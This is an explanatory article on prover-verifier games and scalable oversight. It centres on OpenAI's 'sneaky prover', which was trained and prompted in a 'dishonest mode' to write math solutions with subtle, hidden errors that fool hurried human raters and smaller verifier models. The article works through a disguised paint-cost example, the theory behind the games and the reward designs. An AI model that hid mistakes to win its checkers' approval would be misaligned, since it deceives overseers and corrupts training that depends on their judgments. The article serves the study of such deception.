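# Subtly flawed mathematical solutions and the people who check them under time pressure

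## What is checked, who checks it and how success is measured

A worked solution solves a mathematics problem step by step and ends in a final answer. Language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate writing, produce worked solutions quickly and in quantity, and some of these contain mistakes that a reader overlooks. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write wrong solutions that look right, and gave people at most a minute to judge each one.

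A teacher who marks homework could have solved the problem herself, but checking becomes difficult when the writer is more able than the checker. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) describes the general case, in which an expert has access to the truth but may not report it, and the supervisor cannot tell unaided whether the report is true. This affects the training of models as well as their use, because developers often train them on human ratings. If the raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that merely sound true.

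The mismatch is already plain in research mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts offering full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) called the release "industrial pollution", arguing that a proof becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read and criticised it, and that human attention is strictly limited. One can accept the point about attention without the insult. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November and runs to 17 million lines. Nobody has to read them all because they are written in Lean, a language that allows a program to check every step, which ordinary prose does not.

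### School problems as a test bed

Trials of human checkers need material with known answers that ordinary people can follow. Much of the work therefore uses GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues commissioned from human writers for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The problems take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96, and divides by 16 to get 6 cookies each, so an error in any step would make the final answer wrong.

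GSM8K is no longer a useful measure of what models can do. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) put the accuracy of leading models at about 95% in January 2025 and noted that some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K scores. This matters little for research on checking, which tests the reader, but faulty problems in the collection matter more. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems were broken. Vendrow and colleagues give 5% in their text, but they counted 27 in a sample of 300, or 9%: 26 badly written questions and one wrong answer in the key. One of the bad questions has ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. A rater, meaning a person who marks single solutions as correct or incorrect, may be blamed for an error caused by a faulty question, so differences of a few percentage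 points between groups of raters should be given little weight.

### A wrong solution that reads well

This example comes from late in the training of OpenAI's "sneaky prover", which researchers rewarded for incorrect but convincing solutions. Tom and Jerry want to paint a living room of 600 square feet and two bedrooms of 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet. If they split the cost equally, how much will each pay?

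| Step | Correct working | Sneaky solution |
|---|---|---|
| Total area in square feet | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Area divided by 400 | 2.875 | 3.25 |
| Whole gallons to buy | 3 | 4 |
| Cost of the paint | $150 | $200 |
| Each person's share | $75 | $100 |

The error is the quotient 3.25, which should be 2.875. It is hard to notice after rounding, because a reader who knows that paint comes in whole gallons expects a decimal to be rounded up. Every later line starts from 4, and since 4 × 50 is 200 and 200 ÷ 2 is 100, someone who rechecks the ending finds nothing wrong. Rounding also makes the error larger. The quotient is off by only 0.375 of a gallon, but 2.875 rounds up to 3 and 3.25 rounds up to 4, so the total is a full gallon too high and each share is $25 too high.

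The solution has a second, smaller flaw. It rounds 3.25 up to 4 but describes this as rounding "to the nearest whole number", which would give 3, by luck the right answer. A reader who compared the rule with the number beside it would have reason to suspect a mistake. An even quicker check, which needs no division, is that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet, which is enough, but readers have to think of this check themselves.

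The layout may also make the error harder to notice. In the original, the false division is inside double angle brackets, a convention from GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues used these brackets to give their models a calculator. When a model wrote a calculation inside them, a program computed the answer and replaced the model's result with it. A reader who knows the convention could mistake 3.25 for a calculator's output.

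### Three questions a checker may be asked

A person who checks the paint solution may be judging whether the final answer is right, judging whether every step is valid, or locating the error. Here the three results agree, because the final answer of $100 is wrong and the error is the invalid division step. They may not agree for other solutions, and trials that use different questions measure different skills.

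A solution can reach the right answer through a bad step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, therefore measured both the share of GSM8K problems with a wrong final answer and the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. They did so because a program can discard wrong answers by comparing two whole numbers, whereas a wrong step behind a right answer is much harder to filter out. Two of their models had nearly the same rate of wrong final answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. But the one that learned from final answers had a wrong step in 19.8% of its right-answer solutions, against 11.4% for the one that imitated human-written steps. These step-error rates are uncertain, even though the annotators had a reference solution. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if both annotators had to object to a step, or as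 high as 31.7% if one objection was enough.

A right final answer is a fair sign of valid steps in school-level mathematics, but almost no sign of them at olympiad level. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked 3,400 model-written solutions step by step. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% of those to school-level problems from GSM8K contained an error, compared with 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

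A valid step also needs more than correct arithmetic. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a public summary of the study, gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. One sneaky solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75, when he is 45. Both products are correct, but the first step is invalid because it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3. A checker who only redoes the arithmetic will pass it.

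The third question, where the error is, usually refers to the first error. Zheng and colleagues ask for the number of the earliest faulty step, or −1 if there is none, because the correctness of later steps is debatable. In the paint solution, 4 × 50 = 200 is correct arithmetic but part of a wrong line of reasoning. The task is hard even with this rule. The experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see reference solutions, but the first three did not all agree on a third of the flawed GSM8K solutions in the final set. They agreed on 96% of the correct ones.

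The OpenAI study mixes two of the questions. Kirchner and colleagues told raters to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but labelled each solution by its final answer alone. A rater who rightly objects to a bad step in a solution with the right answer is therefore counted as wrong. If the 3.5% from ProcessBench applies here, this affects few solutions. But that figure comes from other models, and the results of Uesato and colleagues suggest that the share varies with how a model was trained.

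### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker who must say "correct" or "incorrect" can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance is marking a flawed solution as correct, and a false rejection is marking a correct solution as flawed. A model that succeeds in hiding its errors causes false acceptances.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of the two is happening. The table shows four invented raters, who each see 50 correct and 50 flawed solutions.

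| Rater | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Overall accuracy | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% | 50 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% | 0 |
| Lenient | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% | 25 |
| Strict | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 70% | 5 |

The rater who approves everything scores 50% overall but catches none of the flawed solutions. The lenient and strict raters both score 70%, but the lenient one approves five times as many flawed solutions. Measuring whether people can catch deceptive solutions therefore requires reporting accuracy on the flawed half separately.

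The proportion of flawed solutions in the sample also affects raters' accuracy scores. If a model has 95% accuracy on GSM8K, a rater who approved an unselected batch of its solutions without reading them would score about 95%. Researchers therefore often use equal numbers of flawed and correct solutions.

Some studies combine the two accuracies into one number. Zheng and colleagues report both accuracies and their harmonic mean, which is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*) for accuracies *a* and *b*. This measure usefully gives 0 to anyone who approves everything. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still scores automatic checkers this way. The separate figures are also needed, because the lenient and the strict rater in the table have the same harmonic mean, 64%.

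### Advisers, judges and the clock

A rater reads one finished solution and marks it. Other experiments use a judge, who chooses between two answers after hearing arguments. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is wrong half the time. The judge knows less than the adviser but may ask questions. In debate, two equally able advisers argue for opposing answers before the same kind of judge. Each can expose flaws in the other's case, so the judge does not have to find them alone.

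Kirchner and colleagues remark that marking sneaky solutions resembles consultancy, because the reader never sees both sides at once. But a rater cannot ask the writer of the paint solution where 3.25 came from, whereas a judge in consultancy can ask such questions. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tell the judge to probe the parts of the reasoning that seem flawed. Both settings have the same scoring problem. A judge who always believes the consultant will be correct half the time, but never when the consultant defends a wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) averaged each judge's accuracy with consultants on the right side and with consultants on the wrong side. This corrects for judges who happened to meet more of one kind, but it still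 gives 50% to a judge who believes everyone.

With enough time, almost any adult could redo the division in the paint problem, so a trial without a time limit might find few errors to count. The idea of testing hurried people on inputs built to fool machines comes from research on images. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a program misclassifies it, such as a photograph of a cat with a faint pattern added that makes the program report a dog. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, built such images to fool ten vision programs and showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same pattern upside down, so the pattern did more than blur the picture. The researchers chose the short exposure because people otherwise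 make too few mistakes on clear pictures to measure, and because it gives the brain little time for a second look. Viewers with no time limit generally still recognised the cat.

Later work qualifies that last result. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people looked for as long as they liked at two nearly identical versions of a picture and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. They picked the version altered to look more cat-like to a machine roughly three to seven percentage points more often than chance. This bias is far weaker than mistaking a cat for a dog, but it shows that the alterations can still influence people who have no time limit.

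The analogy with worked solutions has limits. People can't deliberate in 63 milliseconds, but they have plenty of time to do so in a minute with a word problem, though they must choose what to check. School mathematics also has correct answers that don't depend on human perception, such as 2.875 for 1,150 divided by 400. Elsayed and colleagues had to address the lack of such a standard, because an altered photograph has no true class apart from what people see in it when they aren't rushed.

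## The game between a prover and a verifier, in theory

The rater who marks the paint solution is checking work that a more able writer may have designed to mislead. Computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1980s as interactive proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier is honest but short of time, and has no reason to trust the prover. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) wanted a procedure that lets a prover prove true statements but not false ones, and that makes checking easy however long the proof took to find.

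Sometimes the prover needs to send only one message. To show that 8,051 is not prime, the prover sends 83 and 97, and the verifier multiplies them. Problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates of this kind form the class NP. Goldwasser and colleagues compared NP proofs to those "written down in a book", and their own interactive proofs to those "explained in class", where listeners can ask questions. Writing a proof in a book is harder because the author has to answer every question in advance. A worked solution given to a rater is like a proof in a book.

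One of their examples shows how a verifier can check a claim by asking questions. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square modulo 7, meaning that no square number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. The verifier secretly picks a number *z* from 1 to 6 and flips a coin. On heads it sends the remainder of *z*², which is always 1, 2 or 4. On tails it sends the remainder of 3*z*², which is always 3, 5 or 6. A prover who can recognise squares can tell heads from tails every time. If the claim had been about 2, which is a square modulo 7, both heads and tails would have produced 1, 2 or 4, and the prover could only have guessed. The chance of guessing 20 flips correctly in a row is about one in a million. The verifier could list the squares modulo 7 itself, but nobody knows a quick way to identify squares modulo a very large number whose factors are unknown.

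Completeness means that a prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, and soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the usual definition, which allows some error. The verifier accepts a true statement with probability at least 1 − ε₁ and, whatever the prover does, rejects a false one with probability at least 1 − ε₂, where ε₁ + ε₂ is below 1. In the example with 20 flips, ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is about a millionth.

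### Who should move first

In a classical interactive proof, mathematicians design the verifier's procedure. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether two neural networks could learn such a procedure by playing against each other. The prover sends the verifier a single message about a yes-or-no question. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover when the verifier answers "yes", correct or not. The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

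The result depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies and on when they learn the question. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders. A verifier that knows the question before it commits can always give that question's answer, so it never learns to check anything. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending uninformative messages, because informative ones would help the verifier reject false claims. If both commit at once, they can get stuck, because a verifier that ignores messages gives the prover no reason to send useful ones, and a prover that sends useless messages gives the verifier no reason to read them. Reaching an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound procedure only if the verifier commits first and learns the question afterwards.

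This kind of leader-and-follower equilibrium is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader chooses the strategy that serves it best, given that the follower will respond as well as it can. An examiner who publishes a marking scheme is like the leader. Students will write whatever earns marks under the scheme, so a sensible examiner considers what they will write before publishing it.

Anil and colleagues tried the idea on small images, each containing one blue or red plus sign. The prover always argued for blue, and the verifier could see only part of the image, so it needed the prover to show it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. In the best of four runs, the verifier still rejected every false claim. A verifier trained with a prover that always argued for the correct answer rejected none, presumably because it had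 seen no false claims in training.

### The game with worked solutions

Kirchner and colleagues moved from yes-or-no questions to worked solutions, so the prover must find an answer as well as argue for it. It plays either the sneaky prover, which wrote the paint solution, or the helpful prover, which earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing.

Let *x* be a problem and *z* a solution. Write *c*(*x*, *z*) = 1 if the final answer of *z* is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier gives the solution a score *v*(*x*, *z*) between 0 and 1, which is its convincingness. The helpful prover's solution is *h*(*x*) and the sneaky prover's is *s*(*x*). The two properties become:

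- Completeness: for every *x*, *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every *x* and every possible *s*, if *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

Under this definition, the helpful prover is always right and the verifier fully accepts its solutions, while every wrong solution scores zero. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that its completeness condition confuses being right with being checkable. A prover that fails one problem in a thousand is not complete, even if the verifier catches the failure. They require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions, which seems closer to what a checker needs.

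The verifier's loss is its average error over an equal mix of helpful and sneaky solutions:

*L* = ½ E[*ℓ*(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)))] + ½ E[*ℓ*(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)))]

Here E is the average over problems, and *ℓ* can be any measure of error that is zero when the score equals the truth and positive otherwise, such as the squared difference.

The prover's reward *r*(*v*, *q*) depends on the score *v* and on whether the solution fits the assigned role (*q* = 1) or not (*q* = 0). A right solution fits the helpful role and a wrong one fits the sneaky role. The reward must meet two conditions:

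- Role condition: *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for all scores *v*₁ and *v*₂. Any solution that fits the role earns more than any that doesn't.
- Convincingness condition: *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂. Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing earns more.

The simple reward *v* + 2*q* meets both conditions. It is between 2 and 3 for a solution that fits the role and at most 1 for any other, so the helpful prover never gains by writing a persuasive wrong answer. The rewards the OpenAI team used in practice follow these conditions only loosely.

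### Theorem 1 and its proof

Kirchner and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, if the provers may use any function from problems to solutions, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier moves first.

Suppose the paint problem has only two possible solutions: R, which correctly ends in $75, and W, which ends in $100. The role condition requires the helpful prover to write R and the sneaky prover to write W, whatever the scores. With squared error, the verifier's loss is ½(1 − *v*(R))² + ½*v*(W)².

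| Verifier's strategy | Score of R | Score of W | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reject both | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stay undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Accept only R | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the verifier can choose any scores, it picks the last row, which is complete and sound. The convincingness condition matters once there is a second wrong solution, say one that leaves out the bedrooms, counts two gallons and gives an answer of $50. If the verifier scores W at 0 but this one at 0.6, the sneaky prover switches to it and the loss rises to ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. The verifier has to reject every wrong solution, because the sneaky prover will choose whichever one the verifier scores highest.

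The general proof starts from a complete and sound pair and shows that it belongs to an equilibrium. Suppose the sneaky prover gives any wrong solution to each problem. The helpful prover earns *r*(1, 1), the maximum reward. The sneaky prover earns *r*(0, 1) and cannot do better, because soundness means every other wrong solution also scores 0, and the role condition means a right solution would earn less. The verifier's loss is zero, the minimum. No player gains by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

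The proof of the converse starts from an equilibrium and requires the verifier's loss there to be zero. In Appendix A, Kirchner and colleagues write only that they "already know" this. Kim and Lee give the reason in their proof of a similar theorem. A perfect verifier, which scores every right solution 1 and every wrong one 0, has zero loss whatever the provers write. As the leader, the verifier could choose that strategy, so its loss at equilibrium can't be positive.

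The rest follows by contradiction. Suppose the helpful prover gets some problem wrong. It could switch to a right solution and earn more, by the role condition, so this was no equilibrium. Suppose instead that its solution is right but scores below 1. Then the loss is positive, because every problem in the set has some chance of coming up. (The appendix considers only a score of exactly 0 here, but the same argument covers any score below 1.)

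It remains to prove soundness, which means that no wrong solution scores above 0. Suppose one does. If the sneaky prover is currently giving a right solution to that problem, the role condition implies that it would get a higher reward by switching to the wrong one. If it is giving a different wrong solution, that solution must score 0 because the loss is zero, so the convincingness condition implies that switching would again raise its reward. In both cases the sneaky prover could do better by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

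### What the proof needs from the verifier

The zero-loss step works because Kirchner and colleagues put no limits on the verifier in the theorem, but the game is meant to help a limited verifier. For example, a verifier that cannot divide 1,150 by 400 must give R and W the same score *t*. Its loss is ½(1 − *t*)² + ½*t*², which has a minimum of 0.25 at *t* = 0.5. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, since the verifier can do no better and each prover is playing its role. But the right and wrong solutions both score only 0.5, so the converse is false for this verifier.

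The theorem would also be less interesting with a perfect verifier. Correctness depends only on the final answer, so a perfect verifier would accept a bare "$75", or a page of gibberish that ends in $75. The equilibria of Theorem 1 therefore include provers whose solutions no reader could follow. Pressure to write clearly has to come from the verifier's limits, which the theorem leaves out.

Anil and colleagues explicitly make a weaker assumption, that at least one of the available verifiers is complete and sound when paired with a suitable prover. Such a verifier must reject every wrong solution but only has to accept at least one right solution to each problem. The proof of Theorem 1 still works with this verifier in place of the perfect one, because the helpful prover will choose a right solution that the verifier accepts, and the loss is again zero.

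Even a verifier that cannot do long division might meet this assumption. In the paint example, another right solution could replace the division with a quicker check by multiplication, showing that three gallons are enough and two are not. A verifier that can multiply could accept this version and reject both R and W. The helpful prover would then stop writing R, although R is right, and write the version the verifier can check, which is what the training is meant to achieve. It is still an assumption that a given verifier can check some right solution to every problem, and it may well be false for hard problems and weak verifiers.

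### Real provers and approximate equilibria

The theorem also lets the provers choose any function, so its proof can assume that the helpful prover is able to find a right solution when it needs to switch to one. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models can't solve everything and that their output is partly random. Their general definition of soundness covers only sneaky provers from the same family of models as the helpful one, so a verifier that meets it might still accept a wrong solution from a stronger model.

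Training also does not reach an exact equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) allows for this by using an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, in which each player comes within a small tolerance of its best payoff. But a small loss is a much weaker guarantee than a loss of zero. With 10,000 equally likely problems and squared error, a verifier that is completely fooled on one of them adds only 0.00005 to its loss. Anil and colleagues warned that systems deployed before they reach equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

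Hammond and Adam-Day proved that if the verifier is allowed to make errors, an equilibrium in the game of Anil and colleagues is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. In their counterexample, one question comes up more often than the others, and the verifier lowers its average loss by doing well on that question while accepting too many false claims on the rest. They restore the link between equilibria and valid proof systems with a game that allows several rounds of messages and penalises the verifier's worst-case loss instead of its average loss. The worst case is much harder to train on, and they caution that their current methods do not guarantee safety.

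### Putting a hurried person in the verifier's place

A rater with less than a minute meets few of the theorem's conditions. The rater has not worked out in advance the best way to mark what the provers will write, may judge the same solution differently on different days, and may not have time for the one calculation that matters. On the paint problem, a rater who checks only the ending is in the same position as the verifier that cannot divide.

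The deeper difficulty is that completeness and soundness hold only for a particular verifier. Suppose a small model has learned to reject W because it checks the quotient. The proof then guarantees that W scores zero with that model, but a second reader who skips the quotient may still accept W. A verifier can also be accurate for reasons that are useless to people. Anil and colleagues point out that it may spot a "tell", a habit in the prover's messages that happens to accompany wrong answers, without checking the argument.

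The theory does not predict that sneaky solutions will become subtle, either. At an exact equilibrium every wrong solution scores zero, so the sneaky prover gains nothing by making a subtle error, such as a misplaced decimal, rather than an obvious one. Subtle errors help the prover only while the verifier can still be wrong, before the game reaches the equilibrium that the theorem describes.

Kirchner and colleagues used small models as stand-ins for people partly because models are cheaper and let them vary the gap in ability between prover and verifier. Solutions that are easy for a small model to check may also be easy for a person, if both lose track of long or disordered working. But models and people may just as well overlook different things. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility seemed to carry over to people, and the evidence for it has to come from trials.

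## How a model was trained to hide its mistakes

Theorem 1 describes an equilibrium but gives no method for reaching one. Kirchner and colleagues tried to approach it by training two models alternately. They trained a verifier to recognise wrong solutions, trained a prover to convince that verifier, added the prover's solutions to the verifier's training material, and repeated the process. They call this checkability training. The sneaky prover was meant to supply the verifier with difficult wrong solutions.

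### Models, problems and instructions

Both players came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. OpenAI says their pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in initial training, differed by a factor of about 1,000. Both had also learned from a modest amount of mathematical text, including human-written proofs. This seems not to have mattered much, since the training went similarly with models that hadn't learned from that text.

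To get enough training data, the team added 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT to GSM8K. They concede that some of the new answers may be wrong, but in a preliminary check, verifiers did about equally well whether they were trained on real or synthetic problems. The team randomly split the combined set in half, training the prover on one half and the verifier on the other, so the verifier could not have memorised the answers to the problems on which it later scored the prover. A program labelled the solutions by their final answers, so no person marked solutions during training.

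One model played both provers, and only the prompt determined its role. Both prompts required a detailed explanation of every step, followed by a numerical answer. The sneaky prompt also introduced a "dishonest mode" and instructed the model to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer, supposedly as a study aid, without pointing it out. It carried a threat of negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious. The sneaky prover therefore had instructions to be subtle before training began. But the prompt stayed the same in every round, so it can't explain why later solutions were subtler than earlier ones.

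Telling a model to deceive may achieve little unless it is also trained to do so. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions in exchanges of up to 12 rounds with a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, which acted as the verifier. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers. When the prompt also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance. These models are newer, the material is different, and Haiku could respond to Sonnet, so the results are weak evidence of how GPT-4 models would have done in 2024.

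### One round of training

Before the first round, the untrained prover wrote solutions from a prompt containing two worked examples. (One of them, oddly, makes the mother of a 30-year-old 126.5 years old.) Some of its solutions were wrong by accident, which gave the first verifier something to learn from. Each round then had the same steps:

1. Take a fresh copy of the small model and train it to score solutions, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
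2. Take a fresh copy of the large model and train it in both roles to earn rewards that depend on the new verifier's scores.
3. Collect solutions from this prover and put them in place of some of the older ones in the verifier's training data.

Both players started each round as fresh copies, so neither kept its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from the round before. The amount of verifier training and the number of solutions per problem stayed the same. Only the mixture of solutions used to train the verifier changed.

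The rounds are easier to compare because the sneaky prover in round 4 started with the same abilities as the one in round 1 and had no memory of earlier tricks. If it needed longer to succeed, the verifier had probably become harder to fool. OpenAI explains that a trick from one round stops working in the next because the new verifier has trained on examples of it, so the prover has to find another.

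### How the verifier learns

In the theory, the verifier's score was between 0 and 1. In practice, it was a number *V*(*x*, *z*) that could take any value, positive or negative, and the verifier learned by comparing two solutions to the same problem. For a right solution *z*⁺ and a wrong one *z*⁻, the loss is

−log *σ*(*V*(*x*, *z*⁺) − *V*(*x*, *z*⁻)), where *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

The function *σ* turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the verifier has ranked the pair correctly. If the right solution scores 1.5 and the wrong one −0.5, the difference is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With the scores reversed, the probability falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. Pairs of two right solutions or two wrong ones don't help train the verifier, because the loss is then the same whatever their scores.

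The formula for the verifier's loss, as printed by Kirchner and colleagues, appears to be missing a minus sign. They say the verifier minimises this expression, but that would train it to rank wrong solutions above right ones. Their text describes the opposite aim, so this is almost certainly a misprint. The similar loss in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which they cite as a model, has the minus sign.

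The comparison loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score on a problem would not change it. The full formula therefore includes a small penalty, *λV*², that keeps the scores near zero. In early experiments, training went much the same way with a standard loss on single solutions, and the team chose the pairwise version for engineering convenience.

### The main reward

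The prover learned by reinforcement learning. It wrote several solutions to a problem, each solution received a reward, and training updated the prover's weights to make solutions like the higher-reward ones more likely. A small penalty discouraged drifting too far from its original way of writing.

The team got the best results with a reward they call signed relative convincingness. First, they subtract the average score of the batch from each solution's score, which gives a centred score *V*′. The reward is then

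- *V*′, if *V*′ is positive and the solution fits the assigned role;
- −*V*′, if *V*′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role;
- −1, if *V*′ is zero or negative, whether or not the solution fits the role.

Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions, and the verifier scores them 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 and −1.5, an average of 0.25. The table shows what each solution would earn if its final answer were wrong and if it were right.

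| Verifier's score | Centred score | Reward if wrong | Reward if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | −1.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −1 |
| −1.5 | −1.75 | −1 | −1 |

If the top solution is wrong and the next is right, the top one earns 1.75, the next earns −0.75, and the other two earn −1 each. Training then makes solutions like the top one more common. For the helpful prover, the two reward columns are swapped.

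An unconvincing wrong solution earns the sneaky prover −1, less than the −0.75 for the fairly convincing right solution. This breaks the role condition of Theorem 1, under which any wrong solution should earn the sneaky prover more than any right one. The team did this deliberately because it wanted convincingness to take priority over the assigned role. The reward therefore encourages the sneaky prover to write solutions that the verifier scores highly, even while its answers are still right. But the most convincing right solutions earn the least, so the reward also encourages it to switch to wrong answers while keeping the verifier's score high.

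A wrong solution just above the batch average earns slightly more than 0, and one just below it earns −1. The average rises as the prover improves during training, so a solution that once earned a positive reward may no longer earn one.

### Rewarding the wrong answer first

A second reward, called the correctness-gated reward, follows the theory more closely. A solution that fits the prover's role earns its verifier score, and any other earns −2, a value chosen to be lower than practically all verifier scores. In the example, the top solution is wrong and earns the sneaky prover 2.0, while the correct one below it earns −2. If the last two are wrong, they earn −0.5 and −1.5, so even the least convincing wrong solution now earns more than a correct one.

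This reward worked worse than the main one. The sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, and its convincingness rose more slowly than under the main reward. The number of training steps the prover needed to succeed fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5, so the early rounds gave little sign that the verifier was becoming harder to fool.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles. After the first round, most right solutions in the verifier's training data came from the helpful prover and most wrong ones from the sneaky prover. A stylistic habit, such as a stock opening phrase, could then be the kind of "tell" that Anil and colleagues warned about. A verifier that relied on it would do well in training but learn little that helps it against a prover with different habits.

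To test for this, the team trained a very small model to tell whether the helpful or the sneaky role had written a solution. They measured its success as the chance that it would rank a random helpful solution and a random sneaky one in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the main reward, this figure was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. Under the correctness-gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

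The explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't prove it, because the styles could have separated without causing the poor results. The comparison between the rewards was also uneven, because the team tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the main reward and then reused it for the gated one. They acknowledge that better settings or more rounds might have helped.

A later system suggests that this order of priorities can work. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a generator to corrupt single steps of correct solutions and a checker to catch the corrupted steps. The generator receives a reward of 1 for a wrong step that fools the checker, 0 for a wrong step that the checker catches and −1 for a correct step. Any wrong step therefore scores higher than a correct one, as with the gated reward. This checker could also have learned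 a shortcut, since half its training steps came from reference solutions and half from the generator. Even so, it agreed with human markings of individual steps better than the rival checkers tested. Changing one step of an existing solution may leave less room for a distinctive style than writing a whole solution.

### Rewarding convincingness alone

The third reward drops the roles and gives the prover the verifier's score, whether the answer is right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues call this iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then added solutions from the whole round to the next verifier's training data. The reward didn't favor wrong answers, but with enough training the prover still found wrong solutions that the verifier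 scored highly.

In this version, the same prover writes the right and the wrong solutions, so the verifier cannot tell them apart by role. Later rounds generally took longer to reach the 20% mark, but the verifiers' resistance to sneaky provers trained on the other two rewards improved only some of the time. A small pilot trial also found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions, and the team concluded that it had no evidence of any benefit to human readers.

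### What happened over the rounds

With the main reward, the verifier's scores for both roles rose steadily within each round. The helpful prover's accuracy rose for most of a round but fell towards the end, perhaps because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The team ended a round when this happened.

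With each round, the sneaky prover needed more steps before its accuracy fell below 10%. It still learned to give wrong answers, but took longer to find ones that the verifier would approve. According to OpenAI, training ends when the prover can no longer find any.

Kim and Lee reproduced the main features with openly available models, a prover from the Llama 2 family and a verifier from the Qwen2 family. They had to make the sneaky prover's task easier because training was otherwise too slow. They gave it the correct answer, so it didn't have to solve the problem to get it wrong, and rescaled the centred scores to have the same spread in every batch. The helpful prover's accuracy again began to fall partway through a round. In round 4, the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the data, and they stopped there.

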